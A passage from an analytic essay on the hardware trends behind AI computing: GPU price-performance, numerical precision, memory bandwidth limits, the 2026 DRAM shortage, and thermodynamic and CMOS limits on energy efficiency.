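Differences in how studies treat precision and tensor cores account for much of the spread. Del Sozzo and colleagues switch to tensor-core speeds as soon as a chip offers them, because silicon used for tensor cores can't be used for ordinary units. Their 32-bit series therefore includes TF32, an NVIDIA format that has only 19 bits despite its name. On the H100, TF32 runs about seven times as fast as true 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's earlier studies kept tensor cores separate. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues' 16-bit series uses 32-bit speeds for those years, which creates a jump when the 16-bit speeds begin.

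Measured growth in speed also depends on which chips are counted. In Epoch AI's earlier data, which include many consumer graphics cards, 32-bit speed grew 28% a year, compared with 51% for NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. But computing per dollar grew about 30% a year in both datasets, because prices rose faster for the data-centre chips. The ranking of two cards by computing per dollar can also depend on numerical precision. Epoch AI found in 2023 that AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX gave the most 32-bit computing per dollar, while NVIDIA's RTX 4090 was about ten times as cost-effective with 4-bit integers.

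The price used to calculate computing per dollar is often an estimate, because large customers negotiate in private and NVIDIA usually announces no official price for its best chips. Prices can also change without any technical progress. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, which together with inflation made the same chip 25% more cost-effective. Competition can also lower prices. Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of renting computing from Amazon in the UK fell fastest around late 2013, when a new competitor entered the market. A lower profit margin raises computing per dollar once, and the margin cannot keep falling for decades.

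The twelve-quarter window is short and contains only one change of generation. But Epoch AI's comparison of the P100 from 2016 with the GB300 shows a 37-fold gain in nine years, which is also 49% a year, so the recent rate is not simply a result of where the window starts.

The nine-year growth rate may still be somewhat high because the GB300 appears to have been scored with 4-bit numbers. The score multiplies speed by bits, which cancels the advantage of low precision only if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. On the B300, a chip of the same generation, going from 8 to 4 bits raises the speed 3.1-fold, from 4,500 to 14,000 trillion operations per second. Its score is therefore 36,000 with 8-bit numbers and 56,000 with 4-bit numbers. The roughly 200-fold lead over the P100 fits only the 4-bit score. If scored at 8 bits, the GB300 would be about 1.5 times as cost-effective as the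 H100 instead of 2.3 times, and less cost-effective than the GB200. The growth rate would fall to a little over 40%.

That is close to the 16-bit rate of 40.8% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, which would have been a few points higher if they had adjusted for inflation. So the two studies agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. For AI chips, 40% to 50% a year is a reasonable summary of the recent past.

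All of the GPU studies use peak speeds. According to Epoch AI's 2023 study, AI training typically achieves 20% to 70% of the peak, depending on the model and on how developers divide the work between chips. If that share stays constant, achieved speed grows at the same rate as peak speed. Raising the share from 20% to 70% would multiply achieved speed by 3.5, equal to about three years of growth at the latest rate, but no program can exceed 100%. The share could also fall if memory improves more slowly than arithmetic speed. Nordhaus's later figures and the CPU series use benchmark results, so joining the GPU trend to the end of the long record would mix two different measures.

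Most of the GPU series include only the purchase price. Our World in Data's, for example, leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. Leaving out electricity alone has made little difference so far. An H100 running at its rated 700 watts for three years uses about 18,000 kilowatt-hours, which at 8 cents each costs about $1,500, or about 5% of the chip's price. As long as speed per watt grows faster than speed per dollar, electricity's share of the cost will shrink further.

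### Where a thousandfold gain came from

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has promoted a faster trend than any of these, which others have named Huang's law. According to an early version, GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, doubling every 1.08 years. In a 2024 talk, Huang showed a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. That implies growth of 138% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, while the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip zeros.

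The table below separates the sources of improvement to show how much each contributes. The transistor factor assumes that the number per die doubled every 2.9 years, the rate Epoch AI measured for AI chips up to 2023. The last row is what remains after dividing the total by the other factors, so it includes any errors in them.

| Source of the gain, 2016–2024 | Factor |
|---|---|
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 4 |
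| Skipping zeros | 2 |
| Two dies instead of one | 2 |
| More transistors per die | about 7 |
| Tensor cores and other design changes | about 10 |

Without the first two rows, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year, and about 66-fold per die. Tensor cores and other design changes contributed more than the additional transistors on each die. The tenfold estimate is close to the 12.5-fold gain that NVIDIA credits to complex instructions.

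Higher power has no row of its own because it results from running more transistors at once. NVIDIA's best data-centre GPU drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025. Over the same period its 16-bit speed rose about 6,400-fold, so its computing per watt rose about 1,000-fold.

### Which gains can repeat

Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers made chips about four times as fast, which added 19% a year over eight years. Two halvings remain, to 2 bits and then to 1, and they would give another factor of four at best. That would add 6% a year if spread over the 24 years to 2050, or 2% a year over the 74 years to 2100. Even this may not be achievable, because models tend to lose more accuracy as the numbers get coarser, and converting the numbers takes extra computation. A 4-bit number can take 16 values, a 2-bit number four and a 1-bit number two. Developers already train models at higher precision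 than they use to run finished ones, so training has benefited less than the rated speeds suggest.

Tensor cores save energy by performing many multiply-and-add steps per instruction, but most of that saving can be made only once. Suppose that handling an instruction takes ten times as much energy as a single step. With one step per instruction, each step uses 11 units of energy, including its share of the handling. With 64 steps per instruction, each uses about 1.16 units. Even an unlimited number of steps per instruction would lower this only to 1 unit, a further efficiency gain of 16%.

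NVIDIA has also made room on its chips by giving up features that AI does not need. Its chips' 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since, and in 2025 AMD's best chip was 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's at that precision. Designers can reassign that space only once. Skipping zeros is also limited, because NVIDIA's hardware doubles its speed only if at least two of every four numbers are zero, and not every model works well with that many zeros.

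Chipmakers can keep adding dies and raising power for longer, but cost and power then rise about as fast as speed. Smaller transistors have been the main source of repeated gains for decades, and on current roadmaps transistor density doubles only every seven to ten years.

A rough calculation suggests that computing per dollar has grown mostly through improvements other than higher transistor counts. The number of transistors on AI chips grew about 27% a year, while launch prices rose 15% a year across NVIDIA's data-centre range and 23% a year for its fastest chips. If speed had grown only as fast as the number of transistors, a dollar would have bought 4% to 11% more computing each year before adjusting for inflation, instead of about 41%. This somewhat understates what transistor growth alone would have delivered, since NVIDIA was able to raise prices partly because its designs had improved.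 But the result agrees with the evidence that the cost per transistor has stopped falling.

Earlier growth also relied on one-time gains. Nordhaus's record runs through electrical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and microprocessors, each of which engineers could adopt only once. When one was exhausted, another usually took over, and the slow decade after 1975 came just before the fastest one in his data. Tensor cores and low precision have likewise kept the price-performance of AI chips improving after density scaling slowed. Del Sozzo and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the rates they measured will continue, since many of the improvements behind them may soon bring diminishing returns. Growth of 40% a year until 2050 would multiply computing per dollar about 3,200-fold. The roadmaps and the remaining halvings of precision together provide a factor of roughly 20 to 45, even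 if buyers receive the full gain in density. The other factor of 70 or more would have to come from designs, devices or price cuts that are not yet on any roadmap.

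## Memory capacity and bandwidth

A chip reaches its peak speed only if memory supplies numbers as fast as the arithmetic units can use them. GPUs keep a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in separate memory chips beside the processor and have to fetch them before multiplying. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can fetch per second, has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed, so for some AI work, faster arithmetic already makes almost no difference.

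### The roofline model

Arithmetic intensity, as *XQuant* (2025) defines it, is the number of operations a program performs divided by the number of bytes it transfers. The roofline model uses it to find the highest speed a chip can reach on a given task:

achievable speed = min(peak FLOP/s, bandwidth × operations per byte)

A program's maximum speed rises in proportion to its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte fetched from memory, until it reaches the processor's peak speed. The intensity at which this happens, called the ridge point, is peak speed divided by memory bandwidth. An H100 can perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations and fetch 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) puts its ridge point at 295 operations per byte. A program that performs fewer operations per byte leaves arithmetic units idle.

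Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every token, the chip fetches each weight from memory, which takes 2 bytes at 16-bit precision, and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte. An H100 serving one user therefore reaches 3.35 trillion operations per second, 0.3% of its peak. A model with 70 billion weights occupies 140 GB and needs at least two H100s, which hold 80 GB each. Together they can read all the weights about 48 times a second, so the user gets at most 48 tokens per second, although the arithmetic units could handle about 14,000.

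Training is different because the whole text is known in advance, so the chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens. This raises the intensity to thousands of operations per byte, well above the ridge point. Reading a user's prompt works the same way. Training still runs below the chips' peak speed for other reasons, including the time they spend exchanging data, but its speed depends mainly on how fast they do arithmetic.

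Companies that serve models narrow the gap by batching, or generating text for many users at once. With 32 users, the chip does 32 times as much computation with each weight it fetches, and an H100 can reach about 11% of its peak. But the chip must also read a record of all earlier tokens in each conversation, called the KV cache, and users cannot share most of it. For Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, Singh calculates that the cache takes 327,680 bytes per token, or 42 GB for a conversation of 128,000 tokens. The chip performs only about 8 operations per byte of cache it reads, however many users it serves. Once the conversations in a batch total about 430,000 tokens, or 4,300 per user with 100 users, the chip fetches more cache than weights.

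Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, make this kind of work more common. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that future gains will come more from reducing data movement than from adding arithmetic capacity.

### How fast memory has improved

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory capacity of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs doubled every 3.29 years and their bandwidth every 3.41 years. For the fastest GPU of each year, both doubled about every 2.7 years. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap in server hardware over 20 years. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports one in NVIDIA's 64-bit speeds. The table converts the growth rates from these two papers into doubling times.

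| Study | Hardware | Arithmetic speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues | Servers, 20 years | 1.3 years | 2.9 years |
| Ma and Patterson | NVIDIA GPUs, 2012–2022, 64-bit | 1.6 years | 2.4 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | AI chips, 2010–2023, 32-bit | 2.3 years | about 4 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025, 16-bit | 1.4 years | 3.4 years |

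Progress per dollar has been far slower. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, before adjusting for inflation, bandwidth per dollar grew 7.8% a year and capacity per dollar 9.0%, compared with 40.8% for 16-bit speed per dollar. If the 7.8% rate continued, a dollar would buy about six times as much bandwidth in 2050 as in 2026. Forecasts of the cost of generating text should probably start from bandwidth per dollar rather than FLOP/s per dollar.

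Growth in the capacity of memory chips has slowed too. Almost all large memories are DRAM, and Ma and Patterson report that makers used to quadruple the capacity of a DRAM chip every three to six years, but that quadrupling it from the 8 gigabits of 2014 will take more than ten. According to AI Impacts, the price of a gigabyte of DRAM fell about tenfold every five years between 1957 and 2020, but the decline slowed after 2010 to roughly tenfold every 14 years.

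### Why DRAM is hard to shrink

A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge on a capacitor, with a single transistor controlling access. To read the bit, the transistor connects the capacitor to a long wire shared with many other cells, and the charge slightly changes the wire's voltage. If the capacitor holds too little charge, the chip cannot detect the change. The charge also leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite every cell many times a second.

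A capacitor stores more charge when its plates are larger or the insulation between them is thinner. To fit more cells on a chip without losing charge, manufacturers have made capacitors taller and narrower. These shapes are difficult to etch and can lean into their neighbours, while thinner insulation leaks more. Logic transistors don't have to store charge this way, so advances in logic do not carry over directly to memory.

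Manufacturers can fit 50% more memory cells into the same space by standing each cell's transistor upright beneath its capacitor. This reduces the cell's area from 6F² to 4F², where F is the smallest feature the manufacturer can make, but the gain can happen only once. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT claimed in October 2026 to have adopted this layout, according to United Daily News's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年* (2026).

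### High-bandwidth memory

Chipmakers have raised bandwidth mostly by changing how they connect DRAM to the processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies joined by vertical wires and placed in the same package as the processor. The short distance allows thousands of connections. The newest generation, HBM4, has 2,048 pins per stack, each carrying 8 gigabits per second, for a total of 2,048 gigabytes per second.

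According to Ma and Patterson's figures for six generations of HBM, the maximum bandwidth of a stack rose 16-fold between 2013 and 2026, as speed per pin rose eightfold and the number of pins doubled. Capacity also rose 16-fold, but only a factor of four came from denser dies. The other factor of four came from stacking 16 dies instead of four, and the maker has to pay for every additional die.

HBM also uses less energy for the same bandwidth. In Ma and Patterson's rough comparison, an HBM4 stack delivers 41 gigabytes per second per watt, and an ordinary DDR5 module delivers 4. But HBM is getting more expensive as stacks get taller and harder to assemble. Ma and Patterson found that its price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth both rose 35% from 2023 to 2025. The price per gigabyte of ordinary DDR4 memory fell 46% between 2022 and 2025.

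HBM also takes up scarce factory capacity. Micron, one of the three main DRAM makers, says each bit of HBM displaces about three bits of ordinary memory (Sharma, 2026, *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*).

### The 2026 shortage

Demand from AI data centres caused a shortage of all kinds of DRAM in 2026. Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026) reports a forecast by TrendForce, a market research firm, that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise 90% to 95% in the first quarter. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites figures from Counterpoint, another research firm, that put third-quarter DRAM revenue 369% higher than a year earlier and shipments only about 4% higher. The average price had therefore risen to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier.

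ITHome reports TrendForce's estimate that HBM4 costs $2.05 per gigabit in 2026 and will cost $3 to $5.50 in 2027. NVIDIA's Rubin chip carries up to 288 GB, so its memory would go from about $4,700 in 2026 to between $6,900 and $12,700 in 2027. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash memory would account for 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The price-performance trends in the previous section end in 2025, so they don't include these increases.

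Samsung predicts that the memory shortage will get worse in 2027 and continue through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung: memory shortage to worsen in 2027*). One reason is that the next generations of HBM need larger dies and more layers of metal, CNews reported in October 2026. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, citing the difficulty of the latest processes and the time it takes to build factories. But memory makers have an interest in predicting strong demand, as TechRadar notes in *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix*.

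Other forecasters expect the shortage to end sooner. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, describes investors' worries about oversupply. In late November 2026, United Daily News reported that TrendForce's main scenario was for ordinary DRAM prices to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028. Memory has gone through many such cycles, and a price spike is weak evidence about 2050. Ma and Patterson expect a return to the earlier pattern once the surge is over, with ordinary DRAM getting cheaper and HBM more expensive. If they are right, the end of the shortage will not solve the cost problem for AI chips.

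### Extending the gap to 2050

If 16-bit speed kept doubling every 1.43 years and bandwidth every 3.41, speed would grow about 113,000-fold in the 24 years to 2050 and bandwidth about 130-fold, so the ratio of speed to bandwidth would grow about 860-fold. Del Sozzo and colleagues also measured the ratio directly and found that it grew 32.5% a year, which gives the same result. Their rate for the fastest GPUs, 30.2%, gives about 560-fold.

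On these trends, a chip in 2050 would need to perform roughly 240,000 operations on each byte it reads from memory to reach its peak speed. A projection based on FLOP/s alone would overstate how fast it generates text for one user by the full factor of 860. The overstatement would be much smaller for training, which reuses each weight thousands of times, though memory bandwidth would eventually limit even large training batches.

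The historical trend is a weak basis for this extrapolation, however. NVIDIA's specifications show that much of the increase came in a single step.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | Operations per byte at ridge point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 19 | 0.73 | 26 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 0.90 | 139 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 2.04 | 153 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 3.35 | 295 |
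| B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 |

The ratio rose more than fivefold between the P100 and the V100, when NVIDIA introduced tensor cores. Over the next eight years it only doubled, and it fell slightly from the H100 to the B300. If the ratio kept growing at its pace since 2017, about 9% a year, it would rise about eightfold by 2050, not 860-fold.

The lower figure seems more plausible, because designers choose how much of a chip's budget goes to memory. Few customers would pay for arithmetic units that sit idle, so designers would respond to a widening gap by adding memory and slowing the growth of peak speed. The FLOP/s curve is still unreliable, because either much of the work cannot use the extra speed or chipmakers add speed more slowly.

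### Ways around the memory limit

The most direct remedy is to keep data on the processor. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, fetching a number from DRAM takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from on-chip memory. But on-chip SRAM has nearly stopped shrinking, and large models don't fit in it. Ma and Patterson point to Cerebras and Groq, which built large chips filled with SRAM to avoid using DRAM, but later had to add external DRAM because language models outgrew the chips.

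Engineers can also stack logic and memory vertically. Ma and Patterson estimate that moving arithmetic into the bottom die of an HBM stack would leave bandwidth unchanged but cut the power for moving data by a factor of two to three. Wider custom connections could also raise bandwidth. The main difficulty is cooling, although chips that generate text could run their arithmetic units slowly to produce less heat, since memory limits their speed anyway.

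Computing in memory goes further and puts small processors on the DRAM dies. Samsung has built a version of HBM that does this. *LLM Inference Unveiled* (2024) gives its internal bandwidth as 2 terabytes per second, compared with 307 gigabytes per second for an ordinary HBM2 stack. The processors typically take up enough space to halve memory capacity, and they can handle only tasks with one or two operations per byte. Programmers also have to divide a model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely interact. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, consider that too hard for data-centre models and favour putting processors and memory on separate dies placed close together.

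To increase capacity, they propose stacking flash memory. They roughly estimate that one stack could hold 512 GB, about ten times as much as an HBM4 stack, and be read at the same speed. Flash wears out with repeated writing and takes microseconds to respond, so it would suit fixed weights but not the constantly changing KV cache.

Lower precision has the clearest benefit. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the bytes fetched to a quarter, which would raise the limit in the two-chip example from 48 to 192 tokens per second. Singh cites a method that stores the KV cache in 3 bits and makes the model very little worse at predicting text. With simple methods, quality falls faster below 4 bits, and as with arithmetic, the number of bits can be halved only so many times.

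Model designers have also found ways to store less data. In Singh's comparison, Llama-2-13B needs 0.82 MB of cache per token, while the much larger Llama-3-70B needs 0.33 MB because groups of eight attention heads (the parts of a model that look up earlier tokens) share stored data. DeepSeek-V2 compresses the data further and needs 0.07 MB. *XQuant* recomputes some of the cached data on idle arithmetic units instead of fetching it. All these methods reduce the data stored per token, but the cache still grows with the length of the conversation.

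DeepSeek-V2's cache is almost five times smaller than Llama-3-70B's, and 4-bit storage could shrink it another fourfold. If the two savings combined without loss, the chip would fetch about a twentieth as much cache per token. That could offset an eightfold widening of the gap but not an 860-fold one. The weights would benefit less, because only the fourfold saving from 4-bit storage applies to them.

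Diffusion models could remove much of the problem because they generate a whole passage at once and refine it over several steps, reusing each weight across many tokens. Ma and Patterson list diffusion as the only current trend in language models that mainly increases the demand for arithmetic. If it replaced token-by-token generation, peak FLOP/s would again be a reasonable guide to usable computing.

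## Physical limits on computation

The industry's longest-range roadmap ends around 2041, but some limits on computing apply to any later design. The most useful ones concern energy. A chip turns every joule it uses into heat, so the number of operations per joule determines how much computing a given supply of power and cooling can support.

### Landauer's bound

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

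kT ln 2

In the expression kT ln 2, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the expression equals 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

A box containing a single gas molecule shows where the formula comes from. Let the molecule stand for 0 when it is in the left half and for 1 when it is in the right half, with a partition between them. Erasing the bit means resetting it to 0 whatever it was before. To do that, remove the partition and push a piston in from the right until the molecule has only the left half to move in. The molecule pushes back with an average pressure of kT/V, where V is the volume still open to it. Adding up the work as V shrinks to half its size gives

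∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

The temperature stays constant, so all of this work leaves the box as heat.

*Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) explains why no mechanism can erase a bit without releasing a minimum amount of heat. The microscopic laws of motion are reversible, so two different states of a closed system never turn into the same state. Erasing a bit turns two logical states into one, so the difference between them has to survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of atoms in the surroundings. The entropy of the surroundings therefore rises by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of heat.

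*Maxwell's Demon* (2026) describes critics who object that nobody has proved the principle without assuming the second law of thermodynamics. Bennett agrees that it is in a sense a restatement of that law. The dispute makes little difference to forecasts, because few people would plan on a computer that violates the second law, and *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that experimenters confirmed the bound in 2012.

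Landauer's bound allows about 3.5 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) notes that this is not a limit in FLOP per joule, because each floating-point operation changes many bits. An H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules (0.7 × 10^-12 joules) per 16-bit operation, which is enough energy to erase about 250 million bits at the bound.

### Why real switches need more energy

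A transistor keeps its state because an energy barrier separates 0 from 1. Random thermal motion can carry the transistor over that barrier with a probability of roughly e^(-E/kT) per attempt, where E is the barrier's height. If the barrier is only kT ln 2 high, the probability is one half and the switch is useless. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, which gives about 1.5 × 10^20 chances of an error every second. It would make about 600 errors a second with barriers of 40 kT and practically none with barriers of 100 kT.

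In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) put the practical floor for reliable digital logic at about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules (0.4 × 10^-18 joules), per switching event. They calculate that one of today's best transistors uses 30 to 50 attojoules. That is about 100 times the practical floor and more than 10,000 times Landauer's bound. Switching energy equals capacitance times voltage squared, and voltage has barely fallen since Dennard scaling ended.

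Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third takes thousands of switching events, and the chip also has to charge the wires between transistors. Mamaluy and colleagues estimate the total energy at 0.1 to 5 picojoules for the logic alone.

### The CMOS efficiency model

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far conventional chips could improve. They considered 4-bit operations and split the energy of each into two parts:

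energy per FLOP = transistor energy + wire energy

transistor energy = energy per switch × switches per FLOP

wire energy = capacitance per metre × length per wire × wires per FLOP × voltage²

They gave each quantity a range of values that a highly optimized chip might reach.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | Earlier estimates of the minimum for a reliable switch |
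| Switches per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | Design of a 4-bit multiplier |
| Wire capacitance | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre | Today's value, improved up to tenfold |
| Length per wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times a gate spacing of 2.5 to 38 nm |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | One for each switch |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Circuit studies and the industry roadmap |

The number of switches comes from counting transistors. A 4-bit multiplier made of 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders contains 368 transistors, which Ho and colleagues reduced to 300 to allow for a tighter design. If a tenth of them switch in each operation, 30 transistors switch. The upper end allows ten times as many transistors for control circuits and assumes that all of them switch. The H100 seems to have a similar tenfold overhead compared with a bare multiplier.

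Wires matter because their capacitance per metre hardly changes as chips shrink. According to Ho and colleagues, industry reports gave about the same value in 2022 as in 2007. Better insulation could lower this capacitance by at most a factor of four. Ho and colleagues left out leakage because modern transistors leak too little to affect the result often.

If every quantity is set to the geometric midpoint of its range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation, which gives about 10^16 FLOP/J. Ho and colleagues drew random values from all the ranges, evenly on a logarithmic scale and with some correlation between them. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J at 4 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. This is lower than the midpoint estimate because a high energy value for either transistors or wires is enough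 to make the total high.

The paper converts this to 16 bits by assuming that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, as the size of a simple multiplier does. Dividing by 16 gives 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency. The range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

The conversion is debatable because NVIDIA's B300 is about six times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, not 16 times. Using a factor of six would raise the 16-bit ceiling to about 8 × 10^14 FLOP/J.

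A bigger reason for doubt is that the model's switching energies may be too low. Mamaluy and colleagues calculate that today's transistors use 30 to 50 times as much energy per switch as the model's highest value, 1 attojoule. To reach 1 attojoule with the same gate capacitance, a transistor would need a supply of about 0.125 volts, but Datta and colleagues, whom Ho and colleagues cite, argue that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts.

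Suppose voltage falls only to 0.5 volts, gate and wire capacitance stay the same, and wires shorten to 190 nm, the pessimistic end of the model's range. With 300 switches per operation, the same equations give about 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/J at 4 bits and 8 × 10^12 FLOP/J at 16 bits. The 16-bit figure is only about six times the H100's efficiency. It is a rough estimate, but it is close to the floor of about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per operation in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most of the 200-fold headroom therefore depends on transistors far better than any the roadmaps describe.

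The model also includes mainly the wires inside the arithmetic unit. Ho and colleagues estimate that reading one bit from DRAM takes about 5 picojoules, or 80 picojoules for a 16-bit number. At their ceiling, a chip could perform about 23,000 operations with that energy. Unless memory also improved, a chip near the ceiling would use most of its energy fetching data.

### When the headroom would run out

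Estimating when this headroom will run out requires a growth rate as well as a ceiling. The table starts from the H100 in 2022 and extends its efficiency at three growth rates until it reaches the ceiling, or one standard deviation above or below it. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured the fastest rate, for 16-bit speed per watt on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. Ho and colleagues cite the 2.7-year doubling time for 32-bit GPU efficiency over about 15 years, and the last row rounds it up to three years.

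| Doubling time | 41-fold headroom | 207-fold headroom | 1,040-fold headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 years | 2031 | 2034 | 2038 |
| 2.7 years | 2036 | 2043 | 2049 |
| 3 years | 2038 | 2045 | 2052 |

The slower rates look more plausible from here on. TSMC's plans imply that the energy efficiency of its processes will double about every 3.3 years until 2029. At a fixed precision, recent chips have improved even more slowly. If the B300 draws 1,100 watts, it performs about 2 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, 1.45 times as many as the H100 did three years earlier. At that rate, efficiency would double in almost six years, and the remaining headroom would last into the 2060s. Two chips are weak evidence of a trend, but the comparison shows how much the date depends on the chosen rate.

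The ceiling on efficiency also limits computing per dollar, because electricity would still cost money even if chips were free. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, enough for about 10^22 FLOP at the 16-bit ceiling. That is about 10,000 times what a dollar of hardware provides now. If computing per dollar doubled every 4.1 years, the slowest rate considered at the start, it would reach this limit around 2080. Halving the price of electricity would double the limit.

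Ho and colleagues also asked how much computing the world could do if energy were the only constraint. They took 5 × 10^20 joules as the world's primary energy consumption in 2021, meaning all fuel and power from every source, and imagined one training run using all of it for a year:

5 × 10^20 J × 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J ≈ 10^35 FLOP

That is about 10 billion times the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. The same energy would allow about 2 × 10^36 FLOP with 4-bit operations, or about 7 × 10^32 FLOP on H100s. Some long-range projections exceed 10^35 FLOP a year, which would require a larger energy supply, lower precision or a different kind of hardware. The practical ceiling is much lower, because no developer will get the whole world's energy and power plants lose much of a fuel's energy as heat.

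### A plateau for GPU speed

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu looked for a limit on the speed of a single chip. In their data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, the number of cores and the process size explained 95% of the variation in the logarithm of 32-bit speed. Multiplying the number of cores by ten raised speed about eightfold, and halving the process size raised it by about 30%.

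"Predicting GPU Performance" extends the trends in process size and number of cores until each reaches a limit. It assumes that process size stops shrinking between 0.7 nm, slightly more than the width of a silicon atom, and about 3 nm. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each, down to about 600,000, roughly the lowest number in the historical data. In 1,000 simulated futures, the median date was 2030 for reaching the size limit and 2033 for reaching the core limit. GPU speed levelled off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, not counting tensor cores.

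Recent chips have just entered this range. NVIDIA's specifications give 32-bit speeds of about 0.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the H100, 0.8 × 10^14 for the B300 of 2025 and 1.3 × 10^14 for the Rubin chip of 2026. But the B300 and Rubin each contain two dies. Speed per die fell from 0.7 × 10^14 on the H100 to 0.4 × 10^14 on the B300, even though each B300 die has more transistors, because NVIDIA used the space for tensor cores. The slow growth in 32-bit speed so far reflects what customers want, and is weak evidence of whether transistors are near a physical limit.

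Larger packages could exceed the predicted plateau without smaller transistors. A package with ten dies as fast as Rubin's, which TSMC's plans would allow in 2028, would reach 6.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s. TSMC's planned package for 2029 has room for nearly thirty such dies, enough for almost 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu reply that a larger GPU costs more, so it does little for price-performance. This supports using the model to project computing per dollar, but not to limit the speed of a single product. The study's figure for computing per dollar, 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, is too high because it is the total a GPU at the plateau could perform in three years, before dividing by the GPU's price.

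The main weakness is the 0.7 nm limit, which is based on atoms and so can't predict when process names, which are marketing labels, will stop shrinking. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used the names as a stand-in for transistor size because the two had moved together in the past. But on imec's roadmap, the process named after 0.7 nm still has gates 42 nm apart, and density keeps rising after it.

The model also leaves out stacking. In June 2026 IBM presented a process that stacks transistors vertically and fits almost 100 billion on a chip the size of a fingernail, as Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*. The chip has nearly twice the density of IBM's 2 nm chip from 2021, and IBM expects the process to reach the market in about five years at the earliest. Stacking can therefore keep density rising, but much more slowly than the old pace of doubling every two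 years.

### Alternatives to conventional chips

Ho and colleagues' ceiling applies to digital chips that represent data as electric charge, lose the energy of that charge at each step, and keep memory separate from logic. Other kinds of computer lack at least one of these features.

**Reversible computing** avoids erasing information. Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run as a series of reversible steps if the program keeps a copy of its input, so Landauer's bound sets no minimum energy for it. Reversible circuits also charge and discharge their wires gradually and return much of the energy to the supply. The slower they do this, the less energy they lose. Hannah Earley, chief technology officer of the British startup Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use by a factor of four. Two chips at half speed would therefore match one at full speed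 on half the power.

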